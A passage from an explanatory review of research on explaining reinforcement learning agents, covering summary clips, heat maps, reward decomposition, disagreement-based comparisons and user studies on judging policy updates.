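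The figure of 12.09 is the most striking, but it is due in large part to how bad the first-seen clips were. Those clips were especially misleading for the weakest and strongest agents, which should have been the easiest pair to compare. Amir and Amir suspect that the strongest agent took more risks early in the game. One participant wrote that it "made some risky turns which will end his play" before the other player's.

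The strongest agent could escape ghosts, and it could also eat power pellets and then the ghosts, but the first-seen clips never showed it doing this. Staying close to ghosts looks reckless until the player eats a power pellet and then eats them. The early clips may have shown only the risk, although nobody tested this explanation. The result is a reason to be cautious about judging an agent from the start of a rollout, but it doesn't show that watching whole games would mislead people in the same way.

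Random clips are a fairer comparison, and the advantage over them is smaller but still useful. Diversity among clips helped only on the hardest pair. When people explained their choices on that pair, they often mentioned a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clip of the weakest agent getting caught by a ghost, or clips of the other agent eating ghosts.

So one or two clips may account for most of the result. This is a concern because every Pac-Man agent gets caught eventually, and a summary that includes a death can make a good agent look bad. Different participants could see different random summaries, but they apparently all saw the same HIGHLIGHTS summary of a given agent. The 48 participants' responses are therefore good evidence about those particular clips, but much weaker evidence about the clips the algorithm would pick for another agent. Amir and Amir recognize part of this problem and suggest that a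 summary should also convey how likely each situation is, so that people don't give one event too much weight.

People could also have identified the better agent from the average scores. The experiments test whether people can rank the agents the same way from clips alone, so they don't show that clips help people choose between agents when they already know the scores.

### Confidence that doesn't track accuracy

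People also rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 7. With HIGHLIGHTS they were more confident than with first-seen clips on two of the three pairs, and they were also more often right. The comparison with random clips is less reassuring. For the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes, HIGHLIGHTS made people significantly more accurate but no more confident. On one of the other pairs people were more confident with random clips, and on the other they were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS. (The paper gives the same name to both pairs, so it is unclear which is which.)

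In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS again improved accuracy over random clips without changing confidence. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised confidence above plain HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest and easiest pairs, with odds ratios of 3.68 and 2.82 for a higher rating, but it improved accuracy significantly only on the hardest pair.

Amir and Amir suggest that people feel confident because they don't know what the summary left out. This seems plausible, since five random clips of competent play look like good evidence even when they miss the moments when the agents differed most. Viewers can judge whether the clips are clear, but they would need to see more of the game to judge whether the clips are representative. A developer who chose a summary method by asking viewers how confident they felt could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

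People tended to prefer HIGHLIGHTS when they compared two summaries of the same agent. Their median rating was 6 out of 7 against first-seen clips and 5 against random ones, where 4 means no preference. In the first experiment, this preference was significant only for the strongest agent, with medians of 7 and 6. This may be because a weaker agent has fewer skills to show, or because its Q-values are less accurate, which leads HIGHLIGHTS to choose worse clips.

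### Adding heat maps

Clips show what an agent does but not which information it uses. A *saliency map* is a heat map laid over the screen to mark the parts that contributed most to a decision. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether adding these maps to clips helps people judge agents.

To make a saliency map, Huber and colleagues started from the network's Q-value for an action and worked backwards to the pixels, dividing the value among the neurons that had contributed to it. Suppose a value of 8 has to be divided between two neurons that contributed 3 and 1. The usual rule divides it in proportion, giving them 6 and 2. Between the network's image-processing layers, they instead gave all 8 to the larger contributor, so the map had fewer highlighted areas. They overlaid the map on the game in green.

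They also had to change HIGHLIGHTS. Their agents were deep neural networks that played the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man from raw pixels. The agents had nine actions, some of which often have the same effect, such as "left" and "up-left". Two of the three agents clearly neglected some actions, so the Q-values for those actions could be arbitrarily low. That made the lowest Q-value useless for measuring a state's importance, so they subtracted the second-highest Q-value from the highest instead.

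This solution works only if the network has learned the duplicates' values badly. If it correctly learned that "left" and "up-left" are both worth 10 and that every other action is fatal, the gap between the top two values would be zero, and the algorithm would skip a life-or-death moment. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report that agents often ignored the redundant actions and always gave them low Q-values, so the problem may be rare in this game.

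Huber and colleagues trained three agents with different rewards. One earned the normal game reward, one earned reward only for eating power pellets, and one received an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost ate it. For each agent, they recorded 10,000 steps and selected five moments, each with the ten states before it and the ten after. They divided 133 people among four groups, who saw either random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without heat maps. Each person chose the better player in each of the three pairs of agents and earned a bonus of ten cents per correct answer. The better agent was the one with the higher average game score in the recordings.

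| Clips | Correct choices without heat maps | Correct choices with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 71% |

These figures leave out 11 people who hadn't watched enough of the videos. Without heat maps, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did significantly better than those who saw random clips (p = 0.014), who did about as well as chance. The result extends the earlier finding to neural networks, but even the best groups were wrong almost 30% of the time.

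Adding heat maps to the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips made no measurable difference. With random clips, heat maps were associated with an improvement of 11 percentage points, but this could be chance (p = 0.062). The tests appear to have been one-sided, meaning they could only detect an improvement, and a two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.12.

In a second task, participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent and described its strategy. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips scored 2.5 on the objects, those who saw random clips scored 1.5, and those who saw random clips with heat maps scored 0.73. The heat maps seemed to help people with random clips on the first task and hurt them on this one, which is odd if the help was real.

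The written descriptions suggest that heat maps had one benefit. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, those with heat maps scored 2.13 for their descriptions and those without scored 1.50 (p = 0.088). The improvement came mainly from participants noticing that the agents relied on the area right around Pac-Man. Clips were more useful for identifying goals, such as eating power pellets. This makes sense because an agent's movements show its goal but may not show what information it relies on.

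Most people who were shown heat maps never mentioned them when explaining their choices. The maps changed constantly as the video played, which made them hard to follow. More seriously, people didn't know what a good map looks like. In pilot tests, one agent's highlighted areas were spread across the screen because it had not yet learned what was important, but some participants inferred that it was considering more information and thought well of it.

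People who had studied AI or done research on it might read the heat maps better. Among them, those who saw heat maps made 2.25 or 2.5 correct choices out of three on average, depending on which clips they saw, compared with 1.6 for those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips alone. But the four groups included only 17 such people in total, far too few to be sure.

Huber and colleagues also scrambled the network's weights one layer at a time to check whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. The maps did, but they depended too little on the last layers, which turn what the network has detected into values for particular actions. A map could therefore show that a nearby ghost mattered without showing why the agent went left instead of right.

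Huber and colleagues describe the choice between agents as a measure of appropriate trust, but it measures only choice accuracy.

### Splitting the reward into parts

Septon and colleagues replaced the heat maps with *reward decomposition*, which splits each Q-value according to the source of the expected reward. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each component *c* of the reward and chooses the action with the highest sum:

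$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose a car can move left or stay in its lane. Moving left is worth 6 for changing lanes, 2 for speed and 1 for driving on the right, for a total of 9. Staying is worth 1, 3 and 4 on the same three counts, for a total of 8. The car moves left, and a bar chart of these numbers shows that it does so because of the reward for changing lanes. Unlike a heat map added after training, the bars show the numbers the agent uses to decide.

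The researchers ran one study with a simulated highway and another with Pac-Man, and analysed the answers of 127 and 159 people. In each study, one group saw HIGHLIGHTS clips and another saw random clips. Two more groups saw still images of the states at the centre of those clips, together with the bars. (The bars change from state to state, so they would be hard to read in a video.)

Participants in these studies judged one agent at a time and never chose between agents. They said which of two rewards the agent prioritized, such as speed or driving in the right-hand lane, or whether it was indifferent. The highway agents had quite different preferences. "Fast and Furious" earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane, while "The Good Citizen" earned 1, 3 and 8 for the same actions.

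In both studies, people who saw the bars identified the agents' priorities more accurately than people who saw clips alone, whichever method had selected the states. The p-values were between 0.014 and 0.018 on the highway and below 0.001 in Pac-Man. Without the bars, HIGHLIGHTS clips led to more accurate answers than random clips in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not on the highway. Septon and colleagues think this is because the highway agents had less room to behave differently.

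Once people had the bars, it made no significant difference overall which states they saw. Septon and colleagues point to two close calls in which the selection may have mattered:

| What people saw | Knew that "Fast and Furious" put speed above changing lanes | Knew that the blue-ghost agent put ghosts above normal pellets |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
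| Random states with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with bars | 55% | 31% |

Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. On the highway, only the groups with bars did better than that. In Pac-Man no group did, so most people answered incorrectly even though HIGHLIGHTS helped in relative terms. These two questions were also picked from many, and the groups were small.

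As with HIGHLIGHTS, people's feelings did not reflect the gain in accuracy. On the highway, confidence and satisfaction didn't differ between the groups. In Pac-Man, people who saw random clips without bars were somewhat less satisfied than everyone else, but those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips were about as satisfied as those who saw the bars, despite doing much worse.

Septon and colleagues concede that the bars may have suited the task too well. A chart that splits reward into speed and lane position nearly answers whether the agent prefers speed or lane position. That is still useful to a passenger choosing between two competent cars with different driving styles, but less so for judging which agent is more capable, because the bars show the agent's estimate of its reward rather than the reward it will get.

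In the grid from the first section, for example, policy A estimates that going left from the bottom right corner is worth 9.5, and then it falls into the pit. A bar chart of that decision would show a large reward for reaching the goal. Someone who trusted the chart would be right that policy A is aiming for the goal, but might wrongly conclude that it will get there.

Showing the outcome as well could prevent that mistake. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) did this for a highway agent in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. From a given state, they simulated the agent taking its preferred action, and then the seven steps that would have followed if it had started with its second choice. In two studies, people who saw both the outcomes and the reward bars understood the agent's preferences better than people who saw only one of them. On the grid,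 such a clip would show the bar that predicted a goal beside footage of policy A falling into the pit. But the studies tested only how well people understood preferences, so it remains open whether the combination helps them find the more able agent.

### When a weak agent selects its own clips

HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-values, so it can skip the places where the agent fails, as it did on the grid. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a weak agent's Q-values may not identify the states that people would consider important. This is worse than random noise in the selection because it could bias a comparison in the weak agent's favour.

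The experiments don't settle how much this objection matters in practice. People significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS clips only for the best-trained agent, which fits the objection. But HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most clearly with the two weakest agents, whose Q-values were presumably the worst, perhaps because even a poor Pac-Man agent learns early on that ghosts are dangerous. The objection is stronger for an agent's mistakes that its Q-values don't reflect, and neither experiment deliberately included such a mistake to test whether the clips would reveal it.

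As one remedy, Amir and Amir propose combining the importance scores of several agents. On the grid, policy A's fatal corner scores 0.5 under policy A and 19 under policy B, which handles it correctly, so the average is 9.75. The top corners average less than 2 if each policy's other estimates are consistent with its mistake, so the combined score gets the fatal corner into the summary. This wouldn't help if both agents had the same blind spot, which is quite possible when they come from the same training process.

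Combining scores also requires a common scale. If one developer divides all rewards by ten, that agent's Q-values shrink by the same factor, and the other agent's scores dominate the average. Amitai and Amir deal with this by rescaling each agent's Q-values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$Q'=\frac{Q-\min Q}{\max Q-\min Q}$$

They then value a state by adding the two agents' estimates. Rescaling makes the estimates comparable but doesn't correct errors in them, and it is sensitive to extreme values. If one agent has a single Q-value of −1,000 and all its others lie between 0 and 100, rescaling squeezes those others into the top tenth of the scale.

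Some clips can also be selected without Q-values, for example by how often the agent visits a state. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared 11 ways of building a summary, using three agents that played Frogger. One agent played well, one could see cars from further away and crossed the road more cautiously, and one was so averse to water that it never reached the far bank. They recruited 82 people and kept the answers of 77. They called the agents "players", hoping participants would take them for humans.

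Participants rated how far each player could progress in the game and how much help it needed. Sequeira and Gervasio then compared the pattern of ratings across the three players with the players' actual performance. In the table, 0 means the patterns matched and 1 means they were as different as possible.

| Clips shown | Error in judging progress | Error in judging need for help |
|---|---|---|
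| Common situations only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half common, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Situations the agent rated highest | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Situations the agent rated lowest | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half highest, half lowest | 0.10 | 0.04 |

People who saw common situations were very good at judging how far the agents would get, but very poor at judging which ones needed help. Rare situations had the opposite effect. A mix of the two worked well for both questions. When people saw only the moments that the agents rated lowest, all three agents looked similarly bad, even though one couldn't cross the river at all.

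More variety wasn't always better. A summary with one clip of each of six types led to poor judgements and the lowest confidence, perhaps because people couldn't tell what the mix was meant to show. No summary conveyed the water-averse agent's weakness well. People thought it needed practice everywhere, but its main problem was jumping onto logs in the river.

These results favour mixing common and rare moments over choosing them by importance alone, at least for ranking agents. However, the three agents had very different abilities, and the error scores compare average ratings, so they don't show how many people would have picked the right agent. Amitai and Amir point out that improving the selection for each agent separately also has a limit, because two good agents may rank the same moments highest and act identically in all of them.

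## Side-by-side clips of where two policies disagree

If emergency stops rank as the most important moments for two good self-driving cars, a viewer who watches five clips of each may see ten good stops without learning how differently the cars merge and overtake. Separate summaries can also mislead when they look different, because the difference may come from the driving conditions rather than the policies. If one summary shows a car in heavy traffic and the other shows a car on an empty road, the viewer can't tell what the second car would have done in the traffic.

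Amitai and Amir designed the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm to address both problems. It shows what each of two agents does next from the same state, using only states where they choose different actions. This is a *contrastive* explanation, which describes something by how it differs from an alternative.

### Splitting off and coming back

One agent, the Leader, plays the game. The other is the Disagreer. Both always take the action with the highest Q-value.

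1. In every state the Leader reaches, the algorithm looks up the action each agent would take.
2. If the actions match, the Leader moves on.
3. If they differ, the algorithm stores the state and lets the Disagreer play on alone from there for five steps.
4. It then resets the game to the disagreement state, and the Leader continues with its own choice.
5. After ten games, it pairs each of the Disagreer's excursions with the Leader's moves over the same five steps, ranks the pairs and keeps five.

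In the first experiment, each clip contained ten states: four before the disagreement, the disagreement state and five after it. Both agents appear on the screen at once. *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations* (Amitai, 2023) gives an example from a highway simulator, where two cars start from the same position and one stays in the top lane while the other moves to the bottom one.

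The Leader's actions determine which states the game reaches, so one video shows only disagreements in those states. For example, a cautious car may never enter the tight gaps where a bolder car would be in trouble. The algorithm therefore runs again with the roles swapped, and the viewer gets two videos. The algorithm also rejects near-duplicates, such as clips that share more than three states or that begin or end in the same state.

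DISAGREEMENTS finds a disagreement by comparing the two policies' actions, without using their Q-values. This is an advantage over HIGHLIGHTS, which could skip the bottom right corner of the six-square grid when summarizing policy A. DISAGREEMENTS would record that corner because policy A steps left into the pit there and policy B goes up. If policy B also stepped left, DISAGREEMENTS would not record the corner.

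The method needs access to both policies and a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. A developer comparing two versions of their own software has these, but the commuter choosing between two car services doesn't, and the companies may not want to provide them.

### Which disagreements count

Two agents usually disagree too often to watch every case. Amitai and Amir first considered ranking disagreements by how strongly each agent's Q-values favour its own action over the other's. They divided the Q-value of each action by the sum for all actions and called the result the agent's confidence in that action. Suppose two cars come up behind a truck. The Leader has a confidence of 0.8 in passing on the left and 0.2 in passing on the right, and the Disagreer has the reverse. Each agent's gap is 0.6, and the two gaps add up to a disagreement score of 1.2. But if both cars are back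 in the same lane ahead of the truck a few seconds later, the choice of side hardly mattered.

For their experiments, they compared where the agents end up instead. They rescaled each agent's Q-values from 0 to 1, as described in the previous section, and took an agent's highest rescaled Q-value in a state as its value for that state. The importance of a disagreement in state *s* is then

$$\text{Im}(s)=\left|V(s^{L}_{+h})-V(s^{D}_{+h})\right|,\qquad V(x)=V^{L}(x)+V^{D}(x),$$

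where $s^{L}_{+h}$ and $s^{D}_{+h}$ are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach *h* steps after the disagreement, and $V^{L}$ and $V^{D}$ are the two agents' values.

If the agents value the Leader's final state at 0.9 and 0.8, and the Disagreer's at 0.4 and 0.3, the totals are 1.7 and 0.7, and the importance is their difference, 1.0. If the paths have rejoined by the last step, both agents are in the same state and the importance is 0. This holds even if one car scraped a barrier on the way, because the formula ignores rewards and penalties collected before the last state.

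The formula can also give low importance to differences in style. Suppose one agent is trained for speed and another to keep its distance. The fast agent ends up in a fast, crowded lane, which it values at 0.9 and the other agent at 0.4. The careful agent ends up in a slow, empty lane, which it values at 0.9 and the fast agent at 0.4. Both totals are 1.3, so the importance is 0, although a passenger would want to see this clip. A disagreement scores highly only when the agents' combined estimates clearly favour one outcome. That is useful for finding the better agent, but much less useful for showing how two competent agents differ. The confidence score that Amitai and Amir set aside would probably have kept this clip.

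### Picking the better Frogger player

In the first experiment, 74 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk compared three agents that could all play Frogger reasonably well. The best agent trained for 2,000 episodes and averaged 110,000 points. Another trained for just as long but was worse at perceiving oncoming cars, and averaged 55,000. The third trained for only 1,000 episodes and averaged 50,000.

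One group saw a HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent, and the other saw the two disagreement videos. Everyone judged all three pairs and could pause and replay the videos. The disagreement group chose the better agent significantly more often on every pair. Amitai and Amir report the effects as rank-biserial correlations of 0.488, 0.486 and 0.244. When answers are either right or wrong, this measure equals the difference between the two groups' success rates, so 0.488 means a difference of 48.8 percentage points.

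| Agents compared | Average scores | Advantage of disagreement clips |
|---|---|---|
| Best and limited-vision | 110,000 and 55,000 | 49 points |
| Best and half-trained | 110,000 and 50,000 | 49 points |
| Limited-vision and half-trained | 55,000 and 50,000 | 24 points |

These effects are very large. They imply that people who saw separate summaries chose correctly at most about 51% of the time when the best agent was in the pair, since the other group can't have exceeded 100%. That is no better than chance, even though one agent scored about twice as much as the other.

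This may be because people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips often thought the best agent looked indecisive, according to their written comments. One remarked that its rival "behaved more like a human". Amitai and Amir trace that impression to a single clip in which the frog hops back and forth between logs. A disagreement clip would at least show viewers where another agent got to from the same log in the same time.

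That clip makes the size of the effect hard to interpret. The advantage was 49 points in both comparisons that included the best agent's summary, and half that in the one that didn't. HIGHLIGHTS might have done much better with a luckier selection. But the pair without the best agent was also the closest in score, so a smaller advantage there isn't surprising. The researchers ranked the agents by their average score over ten games, which may not reliably separate 55,000 points from 50,000.

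The two groups' videos differed in more than the choice of moments. The disagreement videos showed both agents together, and the researchers slowed them down to make two frogs easier to follow. Each agent appeared in ten disagreement clips, five in each video, but in only five HIGHLIGHTS clips. Some of the benefit may come from seeing more footage, at a slower speed, with both agents in the same situation. A third group that saw both agents start from randomly chosen shared states would have helped separate these effects from the effect of choosing moments of disagreement.

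Confidence and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups. The confidence comparison covered only people who had chosen correctly, on the grounds that confidence in a wrong choice isn't desirable. It therefore left out people who were confident but wrong, the ones who most need a good explanation. A method could help by making those people hesitate, and this analysis wouldn't detect it.

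### Telling driving styles apart

The second experiment had no better or worse agent. It used three cars in a highway simulator, all trained to avoid collisions but with different additional rewards:

- ClearLane earned reward for high speed and for a large gap to the car in front.
- SocialDistance earned reward for keeping away from the cars nearest to it.
- FastRight earned reward for high speed and for driving in the right-hand lane, which is at the bottom of the screen.

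The 45 participants saw both kinds of summary. They compared FastRight with each of the other two cars, and each time answered two questions about which car showed more of a certain trait. The correct answers came from the reward functions. This is convenient but slightly risky, because rewarding an agent for keeping a distance doesn't guarantee that it learned to do so.

Disagreement clips led to significantly more correct answers only for FastRight and SocialDistance (p = 0.014), and most of that advantage came from one question. Every clip in the HIGHLIGHTS summary of SocialDistance happened to show the car in the bottom lane, so it seemed to prefer that lane even though it got no reward for driving there.

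On one question about ClearLane and FastRight, the disagreement group did worse, though not significantly (p = 0.187). In some clips, the lane ahead of ClearLane was empty, so it drove faster than FastRight and seemed to give distance less priority. In both cases, a few clips gave a false impression of what the car usually does. Showing two cars in the same situation doesn't prevent this if the situation is unusual.

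Most participants found the two methods equally useful. Among the rest, more people said the disagreement clips were helpful and contained less irrelevant material, but more found the HIGHLIGHTS clips pleasing to watch. Confidence and satisfaction again did not differ significantly.

There is strong evidence that DISAGREEMENTS helps people pick the better Frogger player, but only weak evidence that it helps them recognize driving styles. The scoring formula may partly explain the weaker driving results, because it discards disagreements in which each car does well by its own standards, but nobody has tested this.

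### Separating tastes from mistakes

Gajcin and colleagues looked for those disagreements. They let one policy lead and the other split off, as in DISAGREEMENTS, but ran each branch for up to ten steps and collected data from 1,000 episodes. They kept only the disagreements that passed three checks for a difference in preference. Each policy had to be confident in its action, the two policies had to assign similar values to the starting state, and the value each assigned to its own end state had to be similar too. Values counted as similar if they differed by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example of the fast lane and the empty lane, each car's policy values its own end state at 0.9, so the disagreement passes the last check, although DISAGREEMENTS would give it a score of 0.

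They tested the filter on the merging task from the first section, where a car can join a lane behind or in front of another vehicle. They trained policies with five different weights on making progress, from 0 to 4, and compared each with a safety-oriented policy, a second policy trained the same way, and a policy that had a tenth of the training. The table shows the number of disagreements at weights 1 to 4, with the number that passed the filter in brackets.

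| Weight on progress | Against the safe policy | Against an identically trained policy | Against a barely trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 (0) | 2,910 (0) | 2,691 (0) |
| 2 | 2,779 (182) | 2,000 (0) | 2,001 (0) |
| 3 | 2,464 (216) | 1,843 (0) | 2,006 (0) |
| 4 | 2,756 (927) | 2,000 (0) | 3,000 (0) |

The filter found differences in preference only where the driving differed. The policy with a weight of 1 merged behind the other vehicle, as the safe policy did, while the policies with higher weights merged in front.

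The unfiltered counts suggest that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of how different two policies are. Two policies with the same reward and the same amount of training disagreed roughly twice per episode. At a weight of 1, such a pair disagreed nearly twice as often as the policy and the safe policy did. Several totals are also suspiciously round. If every episode started in much the same way, 2,000 disagreements could be the same two moments repeated 1,000 times.

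One weakness of the confidence check is that its result can depend on the units of the reward. The check converts Q-values into shares by raising *e* to the power of each one, then takes the largest share for each policy. The average of the two must exceed 0.8 for a difference to count as a preference. With two actions worth 2 and 1, the larger share is 0.73, which is too low if the other policy's is the same. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes the values to 20 and 10 and raises the share to more than 0.9999, although the policy behaves the same.

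The output is a sentence, not a video. Gajcin and colleagues ran a statistical test on each feature of the end states and reported those that differed between the policies. For the safe policy, the sentence lists smaller values for position, heading and speed and a larger steering angle. In plain words, the safe car ends up further back and moving more slowly. A passenger would probably understand the plain wording, but the study had no participants, so nobody knows how well people would choose with either the original sentence or the plain version.

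### Rare disagreements and wrong estimates

Five disagreement clips don't show how often each disagreement comes up. Suppose policy X earns one point more than policy Y in a situation that arises five times per game, and ten points less in a situation that arises once every four games. Policy X gains 5 points per game and loses 2.5, so it is better overall. Ten games contain about fifty of the small disagreements and two or three of the large ones. If the estimates are accurate, the large ones are ranked first, and the viewer sees policy Y do better in the highest-ranked clips.

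Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, proposes a score that takes frequency into account. An agent follows its own policy until it first reaches a state *s* and then either continues or switches to another policy for good. The *impact* of *s* is the difference in expected return between the two, measured from the start of the episode:

$$I(s)=\mathbb{E}[\text{return if the agent continues}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{return if it switches at } s]$$

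Episodes that never reach *s* add nothing to this difference, so a state the agent seldom reaches gets a low score unless the switch there reduces the return by a very large amount.

Lee compared two policies on a four-by-three grid with a reward of +1 at the goal, −1 at a lava square and a penalty of 0.04 per step. The robot slips to one side in 20% of its moves. One policy is optimal and keeps away from the lava, and the other takes the shortest path to the goal. The Q-values of their actions differ most, by 0.066, at a square right beside the lava. The impact score for that square is only 0.008, because the optimal policy rarely goes there. The impact score is highest, at 0.029, for a square next to the start, which the robot can reach with a single slip on its first move.

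Impact is the better guide for estimating which policy earns more on average, but a passenger who worries about one terrible crash might still want to see the square beside the lava. Labeling each clip with how often its situation comes up would serve both purposes. Lee's calculation needs a finite list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, so applying it to real driving would require approximations. Lee did not test it on people. Amitai describes a different remedy, an interactive tool that lets people request clips with particular properties, look at a handful and refine the request. Someone who saw a car behave strangely could use it to look for similar cases.

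Wrong value estimates are harder for a viewer to notice. DISAGREEMENTS finds its candidates without these estimates but uses them to rank the candidates, and adding two agents' estimates doesn't necessarily cancel the errors. For example, a disagreement might leave policy A in the bottom right corner of the six-square grid, about to step into the pit, and policy B in the top right corner, next to the goal. Policy A wrongly values the bottom corner at 9.5. Policy B correctly values it at 9 for itself, because it would climb out. Both value the top corner at 10. Before rescaling, the totals are 18.5 for the bottom corner and 20 for the top, a difference of 1.5. But policy A will actually get −10 from the bottom corner and policy B will get 10 from the top, a difference of 20.

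This disagreement would probably miss the top five, and if it were included, the clip would end just before the fall. Running both agents to the end of the episode and comparing the rewards they actually collect would avoid the problem, but it would take more computing time and, in a game with random events, several runs per disagreement.

### When contrast makes things harder

The general argument for contrastive explanation is that people normally explain why one event happened rather than the one they expected, and leave out what the two events have in common. If two policies agree in most states, describing only their differences should save the reader a lot of work.

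*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict what a policy will do. Participants saw a maze of 20 by 20 squares and used a decision tree to predict a player's move from a marked square. The tree was a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the player's position that led to an action. A complete tree gave an action at the end of every branch. A contrastive tree ended some branches with "same as Alice" instead. Participants had already memorized Alice's rule, which was to go up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and to stay put if blocked.

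The researchers varied the size of both trees. Small trees had four or five endpoints, and large ones had nine or ten. Of the 87 participants, 36 failed the practice questions, which left 51 for the analysis.

| Sizes of the trees | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Which was faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference (p = 0.052) |
| Complete small, contrastive large | 83% | 72% | Complete (p = 0.004) |
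| Both large | 90% | 80% | Complete (p < 0.001) |
| Complete large, contrastive small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference (p = 0.68) |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Response time was the main measure, and people were never faster with the contrastive tree, even when it was about half the size of the complete one. They also found small complete trees easier than the contrastive trees for the same policies. Forgetting Alice's rule can't explain much of this, since 98% of participants recalled it correctly when asked. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping a second policy in mind takes extra mental work.

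This is good evidence that contrast doesn't always help, but it doesn't contradict the Frogger result. The participants were predicting one player's moves, not choosing between two players, and they had to recall half of the contrast from memory, whereas a disagreement video shows both agents. The maze policies were also simple enough to fit completely into a flowchart, but a readable flowchart can't cover everything a neural network does in traffic. Contrast is most promising when a full description is impossible and the person is making a comparison. Both conditions hold when people choose between two policies, and also when they judge an update against a version they already know, as in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025).

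Disagreement clips leave out what two policies have in common. This doesn't affect the choice between them, because a shared fault doesn't favour either one, but it does matter for deciding how far to trust the chosen policy. If two self-driving cars both fail to brake for cyclists at dusk, they don't disagree, so no clip will show the failure. A passenger could pick the better car every time and still not know when to take the wheel, or that neither car is safe enough to ride in. To find that out, they would also need to see the chosen car's failures, including those it shares with the other car.

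## Deciding whether an updated policy is better than the old one

Someone who already uses an agent has to compare two policies whenever an update arrives, and the new version may be worse. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) describe a Tesla driver who was using a new beta version of the company's self-driving software when the car suddenly swerved toward a highway median, and the driver had to intervene. Other drivers reported similar problems. Some agents also update in response to their users' corrections, and people may be especially ready to believe an update helped if it came from their own advice.

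In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Matan Solomon, Ofra Amir and Omer Ben-Porat tested how well people judge updates to an agent's policy. Participants corrected an agent's moves, watched the agent before and after the resulting update, and decided whether to keep the new version.

### Corrections that pick a policy

The agent moves around a grid that contains coloured balls, lava and a goal. It can go forward, turn left, turn right or pick up a ball. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or has taken 70 steps. The scoring rule is

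$$\text{score}=4B+2G-2R-3L-0.1T,$$

where *B*, *G* and *R* are the numbers of blue, green and red balls the agent collects, *L* is the number of times it enters lava and *T* is the number of steps. Suppose it collects two blue balls and a red one, crosses one lava tile and takes 40 steps. It scores 8 − 2 − 3 − 4 = −1. If it leaves the red ball alone and spends ten extra steps walking around the lava, it scores 8 − 5 = 3.

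Participants learned this rule in a tutorial, took a short quiz and played three practice games themselves. They then completed five rounds of corrections. In each round, they watched the agent play on one board (a starting layout of the grid), reviewed the game, and gave the move they would have preferred wherever they disagreed with the agent's.

Each "update" replaced the agent's current policy with another of six policies that Solomon and colleagues had trained in advance, rather than training the agent on the corrections. The six policies put different weights on the balls and the hazards, so some avoided lava much more strongly than others. The selection rule chose the candidate whose preferred action matched the participant's in the most corrected states. Swapping in a finished policy is much faster than retraining one while a participant waits.

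This rule can easily make an agent worse, because it counts only the moves people objected to. Suppose a participant corrects four steps into lava. A candidate that matches all four corrections but picks up every red ball will beat one that matches three and otherwise plays well. The researchers told participants that an update could improve the agent or harm it.

### Four ways to present an update

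The researchers recruited 308 people on Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They excluded those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check, which left 280 people across four groups.

| Group | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 69 | A text saying that the agent had changed |
| Same board | 62 | The old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given feedback |
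| Random board | 76 | The two policies side by side on a board drawn at random from a set of 18 |
| Contrast board | 73 | The two policies side by side on the board where their scores differed most |

People in the last three groups then accepted or rejected the update. The notice-only group had no choice, and the system always switched to the new policy.

The random-board and contrast-board groups watched the same kind of side-by-side video, and only the choice of board differed. The Frogger experiment on DISAGREEMENTS had no equivalent of the random-board group.

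Solomon and colleagues measured choice accuracy in two ways. A *local* judgement was correct if the participant kept the policy that scored higher on the feedback board, and a *general* judgement was correct if they kept the policy with the higher average score over all 18 boards.

The contrast board led to the most accurate general judgements, ahead of the same board (p = 0.003) and the random board (p < 0.0001). The same board led to the most accurate local judgements, ahead of the contrast board (p = 0.04) and the random board (p < 0.0001). The comparison between these two displays is most informative when it separates helpful updates from harmful ones:

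| Judgement | Kind of update | Same board | Contrast board | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Helpful | 89.8% correct | 77.7% correct | 0.004 |
| General | Harmful | 42.0% correct | 72.7% correct | 0.0002 |

The groups did not differ reliably in their local judgements of harmful updates. The contrast board had only a minor advantage for general judgements of helpful updates.

The gap on harmful updates is large, but it comes from fairly few choices. The percentages and the test statistic fit 56 correct choices out of 77 with the contrast board and 29 out of 69 with the same board. The 95% confidence interval for the 31-point difference would run from about 15 to 46 points if every choice were independent, but they aren't, because each person could contribute several.

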